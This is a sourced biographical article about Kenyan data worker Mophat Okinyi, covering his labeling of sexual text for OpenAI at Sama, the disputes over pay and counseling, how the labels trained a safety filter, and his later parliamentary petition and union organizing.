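# Mophat Okinyi: from labeling text for OpenAI at Sama to organizing Kenyan tech workers

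## Who Okinyi is and the company that employed him

Mophat Okinyi is a Kenyan labor organizer and former data worker. Data workers label, check or moderate data for technology companies, which usually pay them through another firm. Between November 2021 and early 2022, Okinyi labeled and checked sexual text for OpenAI, the American company that later released the chatbot ChatGPT. He did this in Nairobi as an employee of Sama, an outsourcing firm. Much of his work since leaving Sama concerns how such firms treat their staff. In 2024, TIME magazine put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

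Okinyi's career is fairly well documented from late 2021 onward and poorly documented before that. The OpenAI contract began in November 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast episode based on interviews with Okinyi and two colleagues, reports that the work stopped after five months. He then did other jobs at Sama, left at the end of 2022, and by July 2023 was doing data work elsewhere that involved no toxic material. In May 2023 he helped start the African Content Moderators Union. That July he and three other former workers on the OpenAI contract petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate OpenAI and Sama. TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) reports that by September 2024 he chaired the union and had founded Techworker Community Africa (TCA), a non-governmental organization for African tech workers.

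Okinyi has described his recruitment only briefly. He passed some tests at Sama and sat through two weeks of training, and the firm then put him on what he calls content moderation for ChatGPT. He uses that name in hindsight, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and two of his colleagues did not at first know that OpenAI was the client. Press accounts do not give the date he joined Sama or describe any earlier roles there. His own account goes straight from the training to the OpenAI work, which would put his hiring in the second half of 2021. But he may have joined earlier, because Sama also moved existing staff onto the contract. One colleague had joined in May 2021, and a team leader's group had been labeling pictures of streets before OpenAI's text arrived.

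This biography draws on interviews Okinyi has given, press investigations, the petition, and replies from Sama and OpenAI. The best documented of these sources is TIME's January 2023 investigation. Its reporter, Billy Perrigo, reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four anonymous Sama employees who had worked on the OpenAI project. Perrigo had already reported on Sama's work for Facebook and later learned that OpenAI had also been a client, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. The evidence about Okinyi's hiring and daily duties is mostly his own account.

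Tech Worker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press* lists eight pieces of press coverage from seven outlets, but the reporting is less independent than those numbers suggest. Perrigo wrote the 2023 investigation, the 2024 profile of Okinyi and the 2026 report of Sama's liquidation. Karen Hao, who interviewed Okinyi for the Journal, also interviews him in a book about OpenAI, which is the subject of SuperSummary's study guide, *Empire of AI*. TIME discloses that its owner, Marc Benioff, is chief executive of Salesforce, which has invested in Sama. If that connection had influenced the coverage, one would expect gentler treatment of Sama, but the coverage has been harsh.

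### Data labeling, content moderation and outsourcing

Data labeling means marking examples with categories so that a computer model can learn the categories. A labeler might outline every stop sign and tree in thousands of street photographs so that a model trained on the results can find stop signs and trees in new photographs. A text labeler reads a passage and assigns it a category, such as sexual content, and often a subcategory. With enough labeled passages, engineers can train a safety filter, a model that detects harmful text, and use it to check what a chatbot is about to produce. Okinyi and his colleagues labeled text for OpenAI for this purpose.

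Content moderation is the review of material against a platform's rules. Sama's moderators for Facebook, also in Nairobi, screened posts, videos and messages from users across Africa and removed what broke the rules. A labeler's decision doesn't affect a live post but becomes one of the tens of thousands of examples from which a model learns. Okinyi draws this distinction himself. He says social media needs people to keep moderating it, whereas a model like ChatGPT is meant to regulate itself once people have trained it. He still calls his old job content moderation, and so does most of the press. The looser usage is understandable, since both groups spent their days on disturbing material, often for the same employer. But it makes some of Sama's statements hard to interpret, because the firm's figures for "content moderators" may or may not include the people who labeled text for OpenAI.

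Technology companies seldom hire either kind of worker directly. Instead, they use an outsourcing firm, known in the trade as a BPO (business process outsourcing) firm. The client supplies the material and instructions and pays the firm a fee. The firm recruits the workers, pays their wages out of that fee, supervises them and is responsible for their welfare. OpenAI sent Sama batches of text passages at regular intervals and, according to documents that CBS News reviewed, agreed to pay $12.50 an hour per worker, several times what the workers received.

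This division of roles also splits knowledge and blame between the two companies. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how small a share of its fee reached the people reading the texts. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover infrastructure and other costs. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had hired Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices" and had understood that one-to-one counseling was available. Workers in this arrangement have a contract only with the outsourcing firm, even though the client's price and deadlines affect their daily work.

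*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a study of Sama, describes how pressure from clients affects working conditions there. Labeling work is easy to move between countries, so a firm can lose a contract over a small difference in unit cost. Managers at several levels of Sama enforced a strict regime because they believed that clients would demand it. But some of the better conditions the researchers observed existed because particular clients had asked for them.

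### Sama and impact sourcing

Sama had its headquarters in San Francisco and did most of its work in East Africa. Its Nairobi office was in Sameer Business Park, on the road out of the city's airport, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. Leila Janah founded the organization in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource, from the Sanskrit for "equal". Janah had watched outsourcing make a few businessmen rich and wanted to use it to help the very poor by giving them work rather than aid. With the Rockefeller Foundation, she helped develop the idea as "impact sourcing", which means deliberately hiring disadvantaged people as the main workforce of an outsourcing center.

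The organization became a for-profit business in 2019, with the old non-profit as a shareholder. Janah died the following year. Investors put in $14.8 million and later another $70 million. Muldoon and colleagues see a conflict between the returns venture investors expect and the social mission, though they also report that two backers in the second round, a development fund and a pension fund, were willing to accept lower margins and a longer wait.

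Sama selected recruits based on their previous earnings, employment history, schooling and neighborhood. Those who met the criteria could take a ten-day course called AI 101, five hours a day, with a stipend of $5 a day for transport and meals. This may be the two-week training that Okinyi remembers. Sama reported in early 2023 that 70% of the impact-sourcing hires at its Nairobi office had lived on less than $1.90 a day and 76% had been unemployed or underemployed. Some managers told the researchers that, despite the scheme's aims, they preferred graduates because they learned the work faster. The evidence for this preference was stronger in the Ugandan city of Gulu than in Nairobi.

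Sama (2022), in a defense of its record that it later updated, wrote that it had helped lift more than 65,000 people out of poverty. Muldoon and colleagues report that the company's own count for early 2023 was 65,343 people "impacted", of whom only about 15,000 had worked for Sama. Some 41,000 were dependents of employees, and about 9,300 had taken a short course in digital literacy. The two figures probably come from the same count, in which case most of the people Sama said it had helped never worked there.

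Better evidence for the model comes from a randomized trial that Sama often cites, run by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. J-PAL, a research network on poverty, says 548 participants received the AI 101 course and a referral for a job at Sama, while a comparison group of 281 received neither. Muldoon and colleagues report that over three years, average earnings were 40% higher among those who got the training and the job opportunity. The trial gives good reason to believe that a chance at a Sama job was better than the alternatives open to these applicants. It doesn't show whether the wage was enough to live on, and the trial's hires tagged images and classified data, which is very different from reading descriptions of sexual abuse.

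### Pay and contracts inside the firm

Muldoon and colleagues from Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on working conditions, visited two Sama centers in Nairobi and one in Gulu in April and May 2023. They watched the production floors, read company documents and interviewed 46 workers and managers for 45 to 75 minutes each. Sama had volunteered for the study. It arranged most of the interviews and held them in its own meeting rooms, which might have biased the findings in its favor. To guard against this, the researchers also found current and former employees on their own and kept their identities from management.

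Sama advertised a living wage as its minimum, and its own staff calculated that wage for Kenya in 2022 as 27,469 shillings a month, about $201. One worker in Kenya showed the researchers a payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings, 13% less. Another said that newcomers started on 20,000, and a third reported 28,000, slightly above the living wage. A senior employee, asked about the shortfall, said "it doesn't surprise me". A senior manager described the living wage as a benchmark and said that everyone reached it once bonuses and benefits were included.

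Sama describes much better pay and conditions. It wrote that content moderators earned three times Kenya's minimum wage and twice the living wage, worked no more than 37.4 hours a week, and could see a counselor at any hour. It also said that all employees received healthcare, pensions and food subsidies, and that those who joined in 2022 more than doubled their previous earnings on average. These statements do not directly contradict the researchers' payslips, since the highest multiples apply to moderators and the low payslips came from ordinary labelers. However, in an earlier defense quoted by the Associated Press (2026), Sama gave a different multiple, putting pay at four times the local minimum.

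Job security was weaker. Managers told the researchers that most employees had yearly contracts, but most of the workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months, and a few had contracts of one week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", keeping them on its books without pay until another project came up, sometimes for months. Managers estimated that about 1,000 people were on the bench at any time, with 2,000 more trained and waiting and some 40,000 applications on file. Anyone who complained knew the firm could easily replace them. The working day lasted ten hours, including an hour of breaks, and software logged whether each person was productive or idle. Workers who missed their targets said they worked unpaid overtime. Several interviewees also said that male managers had demanded sex in return for jobs.

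Workers who had worked at other outsourcing firms nevertheless tended to rate Sama among the better employers in the region, and one senior manager put its wages 10 to 15% above the market. Sama also responded to criticism by raising base pay to the living wage, making twelve-month contracts standard, dropping its screen-monitoring software and setting up systems to prevent unpaid overtime. The researchers confirmed these changes with some workers, and Fairwork raised the company's score from 0 out of 10 in August 2023 to 5 out of 10 that December. Okinyi had left at the end of 2022, before the changes. The fieldwork took place a year after the OpenAI contract ended, at a company that mostly labeled images, so it is evidence about the employer and only indirectly about his team.

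### The redundancies and liquidation of 2026

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, when its last moderation contract ended, but kept labeling data for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta and Sama had been in court in Kenya since 2022, and in 2023 about 200 former Facebook moderators sued over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support, seeking $1.6 billion. The moderators' case was still open in April 2026. It has no direct bearing on the OpenAI contract.

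In March 2026, press reports described Sama workers reviewing footage from Meta's camera glasses in which people were having sex or using the bathroom. Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying that the company did not meet its standards. On April 16, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta program. Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In a statement carried by Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees after Facebook parent Meta ends Nairobi office*, Sama said its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counseling from licensed practitioners. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* noted that Kenyan outsourcing as a whole depends heavily on a handful of foreign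 clients.

On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. Sama blamed the litigation, but that explanation is probably incomplete, since seven months earlier the company had lost the client that supported a large part of its Nairobi operation.

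## Labeling and checking text for OpenAI, 2021–2022

OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. The company wanted a filter to catch them. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama set up a team for each subject. OpenAI confirmed that the labeling contributed to a detection tool the company later built into ChatGPT and helped it remove toxic text from training data.

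### From passage to safety filter

In August 2022, five months after Sama's last delivery, OpenAI researchers published *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), which describes how they build such a filter. They don't name the firms that supplied their labelers, but they are probably describing the system that Okinyi's team worked on, because their categories for sexual text closely match the ones that Richard Mathenge, who led the team, listed for TheWrap.

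OpenAI first chose the passages. Some came from public datasets and web pages, and some from text that customers had sent through OpenAI's models, with personal details masked. OpenAI had GPT-3 write others because real examples of certain harms were scarce. To choose among customer passages, the researchers ran them through the current version of the filter, which scored each one by its probability of being harmful. They took some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain.

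This selection made labeling more efficient but more unpleasant. In an experiment by Markov and colleagues, about 1.5% of randomly chosen passages contained sexual content, compared with 25.5% of those chosen with the filter's help. It is uncertain whether OpenAI chose Sama's batches this way. But each team at Sama specialized in one kind of harm, so the share of harmful passages in its batches may have been even higher.

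A labeler then read each passage and gave it a category. Sexual text had four grades. S0 was for non-erotic material such as sex education, S1 for erotic content that depicted nothing illegal, S2 for sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, and S3 for sexual content involving minors. The filter was meant to catch everything except S0.

Suppose a labeler receives this invented passage: "They kissed on the doorstep, and she asked him to stay the night." The labeler marks it S1 because both characters are adults and the scene implies sex. A quality analyst, a senior labeler who checks other labelers' work, changes the label to S0 because the passage contains no erotic description. If the instructions don't cover such a case, someone has to ask OpenAI. Perrigo describes a real query of this kind from early March 2022, when a labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether a long piece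 of erotic fiction counted as sexual violence, because one character's consent was ambiguous. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply.

OpenAI also audited the labels itself. About 97% of randomly chosen passages were harmless, so a labeler who marked everything harmless would have agreed with the auditor almost every time. Because simple agreement was a poor measure, the auditors reviewed ten passages in each category that labelers had marked harmful and ten that the filter had rated as probably harmful. The first group showed how often labelers flagged harmless text, and the second showed how often they missed harmful text. The researchers used the results to retrain labelers and rewrite unclear instructions.

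In the last step, OpenAI took a GPT model already trained on general text and trained it further on the labeled passages, so that its scores moved toward the labels. If the filter had given the doorstep sentence a 0.7 for sexual content, training on its S0 label would lower that score. When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 human-labeled passages of customer text to the training data, the filter's accuracy on sexual content rose from 0.73 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They don't say how many of those labels came from Nairobi.

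### Okinyi's role and the size of the teams

The Wall Street Journal places Okinyi on the sexual-content team, and TheWrap calls him a "QA analyst", or quality analyst, on Mathenge's team. The episode notes for The Wall Street Journal's *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023) mention interviews with "some quality analysts" in Kenya, which is consistent with TheWrap's description, but the notes don't name them. The Journal's print report of the same month, *Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers*, came from the same reporting trip. Published accounts do not establish whether Okinyi checked other people's labels from the start or first labeled passages himself.

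TIME instead describes him as a "former content moderator" whose job was to read and label text. The two descriptions are compatible, since an analyst must read a passage before judging its label. The word "moderator" probably comes from the filter's purpose. OpenAI's researchers call it a content moderation system, and the company offers it to developers as its "Moderation endpoint". The name of the union Okinyi later helped start has reinforced the usage.

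Perrigo counted around three dozen workers across the three teams, The Wall Street Journal about 50, and the Guardian 51. The higher figures may include people who joined later or left early. A Quartz headline listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450* refers to 200 Kenyans, but that number probably comes from the roughly 200 jobs that Sama cut when it stopped moderating for Facebook. Even 51 people would have been a small part of OpenAI's outside workforce. OpenAI put the number of people doing this kind of work at more than 1,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Worst Experience... Trauma from Grotesque Content, Another Harm of AI Popularity*, a summary of the Journal's print report.

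### Workload

Okinyi told an interviewer that he could classify more than 700 texts a day. Three of the employees Perrigo interviewed said Sama expected 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70. Over nine hours without breaks, Okinyi's figure allows less than 47 seconds per text, the employees' figures about two to four minutes, and Sama's nearly eight minutes.

| Source of the figure | Passages per shift | Time per passage |
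|---|---|---|
| Okinyi | 700 | 46 seconds |
| Employees, upper figure | 250 | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Employees, lower figure | 150 | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| Sama | 70 | 7 minutes 43 seconds |

Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, according to Perrigo. At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read about 180 words in 46 seconds, with no time left to think, so nobody could have read 700 long passages in a shift. But the Journal reports that the first passages were no more than two sentences and that later ones grew to five or six paragraphs, so a count of 700 is believable for the early weeks but very hard to believe for the later ones.

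Okinyi's role may explain part of the gap. An analyst who confirms or corrects a label has less to decide than the person who chose it, and one analyst might check the output of several labelers. Three labelers who each finished 233 passages would give an analyst about 700 to check. However, Okinyi used the word "classify" and did not say that the number included checking. The number is best read as a peak, probably reached with short texts, rather than his average over the whole contract.

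The value of the contracts gives a rough check on the other figures. OpenAI said they were worth about $150,000 in total, which would pay for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. In that time, workers would label about 93,000 passages at Sama's pace, or between 200,000 and 333,000 at the employees' pace. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better if one person labeled each passage. If several people labeled each passage, the employees' figures fit too. The employees were also describing what Sama expected of them, which may have been more than they usually labeled. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets.

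### Pay and OpenAI's fee

Junior labelers earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings a month, about $170, according to three employees. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Perrigo calculated that this came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target. Quality analysts could take home up to $2 an hour if they met all their targets, which is the best available estimate of Okinyi's maximum pay. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

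A labeler's basic salary was well below Sama's living-wage figure of 27,469 shillings. The bonus for explicit content raised pay before commission to about 29,600 shillings, slightly above that figure.

Sama disputed Perrigo's range and said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it would not say which jobs paid near the top. Mathenge, who as a team leader should have been among the better paid, told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less. Sama also gave Quartz a monthly range, which the technology news site Condia quotes as 26,600 to 40,000 shillings, or $210 to $323. For the 37.4-hour week that Sama says its moderators worked, that is $1.30 to $2 an hour, almost exactly Perrigo's range. For a week of five nine-hour shifts, it is $1.08 to $1.66. Sama may have meant pay across the whole firm and before tax, but its monthly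 figures are closer to the lower estimates than to its own hourly range.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what workers on the project took home. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover other costs, including the pay of quality analysts and team leaders, which is fair but incomplete. If OpenAI paid only for labelers' hours, the fee for each hour also had to cover part of Okinyi's and Mathenge's wages. But even with an analyst earning $2 an hour for every three labelers and a team leader earning $3.74 an hour for every ten, take-home pay would account for only about $2.50 of the $12.50. The rest went to taxes, benefits, premises, equipment and Sama's margin, which Sama did not break down in its statement.

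### Warnings and counseling

Workers complained that nobody had properly told them what the job involved and that the counseling was poor. In their later petition to parliament, Okinyi and three colleagues said that their temporary contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". Markov and colleagues, however, write of OpenAI's labelers in general that counselors vetted all of them beforehand, that they learned of the risks before opting in, and that they could opt out at any time. They may have been describing arrangements at other firms, since Sama had stopped working for OpenAI by then. If they meant Sama as well, their account conflicts with the petitioners'.

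Both sides agree that Sama offered counseling. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Okinyi told the Journal that sessions lasted 30 minutes to an hour and that counselors asked basic questions, such as how his day had been. He wanted professionals, and Mathenge likewise told TheWrap that the counselor was not qualified. These accounts agree, but Perrigo's interviewees were anonymous and may have included Okinyi or Mathenge, so the accounts may come from fewer than six people.

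Sama called the claim about group sessions "incorrect" and said employees could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. In a reply to Quartz, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company also mentioned rooms for counseling, meditation and prayer. It told the Journal that its leadership had not known of the work's psychological impact, and told TIME in 2024 that nobody had raised mental health complaints while employed there. Neither side has published attendance records or the therapists' credentials, which could settle much of this dispute.

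OpenAI said that it had not been aware of the working conditions at Sama, which was responsible for pay and mental health provision. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material, and that only people with specific training would handle it. OpenAI's public statements do not describe any checks it made on these safeguards during the work.

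### The end of the contract

The contracts were due to run until November 2022, but Sama ended them about eight months early. In February 2022 it had begun a separate pilot project for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, Sama delivered 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50, about 56 cents each. Some of the images were illegal under American law, and the document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

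Sama said that its agreement for the pilot had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" after work began. After its East African staff objected, Sama stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel all its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said that it had never wanted images of child abuse, had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the problem, and had not opened the files.

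Staff heard other explanations. Four employees said their managers attributed the decision to TIME's February 14 investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior executives that Sama would be "winding down the OpenAI work". At a meeting in late February, human resources staff told the workers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to disturbing content. These reasons are compatible, since a company already facing bad publicity over such material had a strong motive to drop a client whose requests had just become a legal risk. The timing alone can't show which reason mattered more.

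Later statements from both companies are less helpful. Sama told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That describes the image collection but not the text labeling, which went on for months under signed contracts. OpenAI told TheWrap that when it asked Sama about working conditions, Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation. Sama announced that exit only in January 2023, so the exchange probably happened long after the contracts had ended.

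Accounts differ on whether the work ended in February or March 2022. The AI Incident Database's editors reconcile the dates by explaining that workers learned of the cancellation in February and Sama delivered the last labeled data in March. The labeler's question about ambiguous consent dates from early March, which confirms that some people were still working after the announcement.

At the February meeting, workers objected that the job was how they provided for their families. Sama moved most of them to lower-paying projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. Okinyi stayed at Sama, but the Journal does not name the projects he moved to or the company he joined after he left.

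## The petition to parliament and the content moderators' union

To change how firms like Sama treat their staff, Okinyi helped start a union in May 2023 through which workers could bargain with their employers. In July, within seven months of leaving Sama, he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's National Assembly, which could investigate the firms and change the law. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* reports that the petitioners also took part in the union and that Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns for tech workers, backed both efforts.

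### The petitioners' complaints

The petitioners were Okinyi, Richard Mathenge, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, they wrote on behalf of the whole group that had labeled text for OpenAI. Mercy Mutemi, a Nairobi lawyer who also represents social media moderators, urged lawmakers to act on the petition. Truthout quotes a lawyer it calls Mercy Sumbi, apparently the same person, as saying "we have filed a petition".

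Press accounts give different dates for the petition's filing. *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya*, an article on the website of the Tanzanian newspaper Mwananchi, puts it about a week after a June 2 court ruling. Citizen Digital puts it two months after the union's launch on May 1. July is more likely, because TechCrunch covered the petition on July 14 and the Guardian did on August 2.

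The four complained that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts without properly explaining that they would read descriptions of rape, child abuse, murder and suicide. They also said that they had received no psychological support during the contract and that the work had seriously harmed their mental health. Sama denied the claim that they received no support, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*, which summarizes the TechCrunch and Guardian reports. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because Okinyi had told The Wall Street Journal about counseling sessions and complained only that they were of little use. Privacy International's wording, that Sama offered "little" support, is closer to what the workers said elsewhere.

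The petitioners also complained that Sama sent the workers away when the OpenAI contract ended, without providing medical care or paying them all it owed. This can't be true of the whole group, since Sama moved most of them to other projects and Okinyi stayed for most of another year. The petitioners may have meant the minority who lost their jobs at once, or their own later departures. Neither Mwananchi nor Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* gives the amount owed.

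Their broadest complaint was that American companies used outsourcing to export harmful work to young Kenyans, who were poorly paid, had less protection than full-time employees and could lose their jobs at any time. There is stronger evidence for this than for the complaint about unpaid dues, including the gap between OpenAI's fee and the workers' pay and the short contracts common at Sama.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told ITWeb Africa that the company recognized this was "challenging work" and believed people should do it "humanely and willingly", so it had written and shared its own ethical and wellness standards for data annotators. In its reply, OpenAI did not address the petitioners' specific claims about their health or explain how it checked that contractors followed the standards. The lack of detail about checks matters because OpenAI has said it was unaware of the conditions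 at Sama.

### The demands

Mutemi described the petition as a request to investigate how OpenAI and Sama "got away with such exploitation", and much of the press coverage also focused on OpenAI. The requests that Citizen Digital and Nairobi News list deal mostly with outsourcing firms, the Ministry of Labour and the law. The petitioners asked the National Assembly to:

- investigate working conditions and operations at Sama and at other firms in Kenya that do moderation and AI work for companies such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI;
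- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the young Kenyans who worked for these firms;
- recommend ways to end the exploitation, including withdrawing the licenses of companies that contributed to it;
- pass a law regulating the outsourcing of harmful technology work and protecting the people who do it;
- amend the Employment Act of 2007 to protect outsourced workers;
- amend the occupational health law to make exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard.

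The last of these had support from outside the group. In the June 2 ruling, on a case brought by Facebook moderators, Judge Byram Ongaya ordered five bodies, including the Ministry of Labour and the Attorney-General, to review whether the law protected digital workers. Mwananchi reports that Ongaya relied on affidavits in which both the moderators and Sama accepted that moderation was hazardous to mental health. In May 2024 Musa Nyandusi, the ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, told The Standard that the government had recognized "some loopholes" in its policy.

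The main argument against tougher rules is that they could drive jobs away. President William Ruto was promoting digital work for foreign companies as a source of employment, and clients can easily move labeling to another country. Mathenge told The Standard that bringing in investors to reduce youth unemployment was good, but that people needed decent working conditions. Mutemi called it "exploitation not investment" when a company failed to take the necessary precautions.

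### How a petition passes through the National Assembly

Anyone may petition Kenya's parliament on any matter within its authority, including a request to make or amend a law, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Petition to Parliament*. Under a statute on petitions (Parliament of Kenya, 2012), the petitioner submits the document to the Clerk of the House, or a member of parliament presents it with the Speaker's consent. The Clerk has seven days to check whether the petition meets the legal requirements. If it does, the Clerk forwards it to the Speaker for tabling, which puts it formally before the House. After the House decides, the Clerk has 15 days to notify the petitioner in writing.

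Most petitions go to the Public Petitions Committee, though some go to a specialist committee, such as the one on transport. The committee usually has about three months to report, judging by the due dates in the National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), but it often takes much longer. The table shows the dates for a petition to ban TikTok and three petitions about work.

| Petition | Presented | Report due | Report tabled | House adopted report |
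|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on TikTok | August 15, 2023 | November 15, 2023 | September 25, 2024 | February 18, 2026 |
| Dismissals at a flower company | December 5, 2023 | March 5, 2024 | April 23, 2025 | None listed |
| Protection for app-based motorcycle riders | September 18, 2024 | February 11, 2025 | February 20, 2025 | April 2, 2025 |
| Labor practices at a sugar company | April 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | Pending in August 2026 | None listed |

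The committee can take evidence from the companies involved. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Report of the Public Petitions Committee regarding Banning of TikTok in Kenya* records submissions from TikTok's management, the information ministry and Majorel, the outsourcing firm that employed TikTok moderators in Nairobi. A similar inquiry into Sama could have produced contracts, counseling records and an account of how the firm spent OpenAI's fee.

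The committee cannot grant a petitioner's requests itself. It writes a report with recommendations, which may differ from what the petitioner wanted, and the House may debate and adopt the report. In the TikTok case, the committee rejected a ban and proposed tighter regulation instead, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. Even after a favorable report on Okinyi's petition, Parliament would still have had to pass a bill to change the Employment Act, and a licensing authority would have had to act to withdraw a company's license.

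### No recorded outcome

The National Assembly's petition tracker does not list the petition or any outcome for it. As of August 20, 2026, the tracker covered 118 petitions presented since November 2022, none of them about Sama, OpenAI or the working conditions of data workers. The only one that mentions AI in its title asks for a law on a robotics and AI society.

The tracker lists only petitions that reached the House, so the petition's absence doesn't mean that parliament rejected it. Many others seem to have stopped earlier. The petition numbers for 2023 run up to 82, but 29 are missing. Three of the missing numbers, 37 to 39, fall between a petition presented in late June and one presented in early August. The petition from Okinyi's group may have had one of these numbers and stalled because the Clerk found a fault in it or because nobody tabled it. The 2012 statute requires the Clerk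 to keep a public register of all petitions, which should show what happened.

In an article that appears to date from early 2024, Mwananchi wrote that OpenAI had yet to respond to the petition before the National Assembly. In May 2024, The Standard described the petition as awaiting action. OpenAI declined to respond to The Standard, and the statement from Sama that the newspaper printed did not address the petition's demands.

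### The Meta lawsuits and the outsourcing bill

Nairobi News reported that the four petitioners had not taken Sama or OpenAI to court, but the petition is easy to confuse with the lawsuits by Facebook moderators. Citizen Digital called it "court documents", and Privacy International used the word "sue" in its headline.

The lawsuits are separate cases about Sama's work for Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued for damages over alleged violations of Kenyan labor law. The larger group that sued in 2023 also alleged unfair dismissal, after Majorel took over the work from Sama. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that a judge sent the group's case to mediation that August, but the talks collapsed in October. Press accounts name Okinyi as a petitioner to parliament but not as a party to either lawsuit.

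Parliament later took up outsourcing, but not in the way the petitioners had wanted. According to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 would regulate outsourcing firms and make them liable for workers' claims. But The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* reports that the bill would also shield international companies from lawsuits over labor and human rights violations. Thirty-five tech workers challenged it in the High Court, arguing that the Senate had passed it without public participation. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* gives a hearing date of October 14, 2025, and reports that the Majority Leader confirmed tech companies had threatened to withdraw their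 investments unless the bill passed.

Both descriptions of the bill can be true, since a law can make the outsourcing firm liable while protecting its client. Such a law would probably be a bad deal for workers in Okinyi's position, because they could bring a claim only against their direct employer. An employer in liquidation, as Sama now is, may have little left to pay them.

### The African Content Moderators Union

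The union began on Labour Day, May 1, 2023, at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi. More than 150 workers attended, according to *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023) by Foxglove, which was also there. They moderated for TikTok, YouTube and Facebook or had worked on ChatGPT. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reports 200 workers, all from Sama and Majorel, covering 14 African languages. The workers resolved to register the union, which Musau's *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise* (2023) calls the Content Moderators Union. Its founders call it the African Content Moderators Union.

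People who had labeled text for OpenAI were a minority at the meeting. Even if all 51 workers in the highest estimate of Sama's OpenAI teams had attended, they would have made up about a third of the 150 attendees. Most of the people Okinyi was helping to organize there must instead have moderated social media, which explains the union's name.

The union decided to admit moderators from any major tech firm, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Workers at Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT to register first African content moderators* (2023). An earlier group, the Alliance, had been limited to one workplace. Motaung and more than 100 colleagues who moderated Facebook at Sama formed it in 2019 to negotiate over pay and mental health care. The Media Hub, which is openly sympathetic to the workers, reports that Facebook and Sama ignored their demands, the group collapsed and Motaung had to leave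 Kenya. Broader membership gave the new union some protection against such a defeat and meant it could survive the loss of a single contract, a real danger because Sama had just stopped all moderation work.

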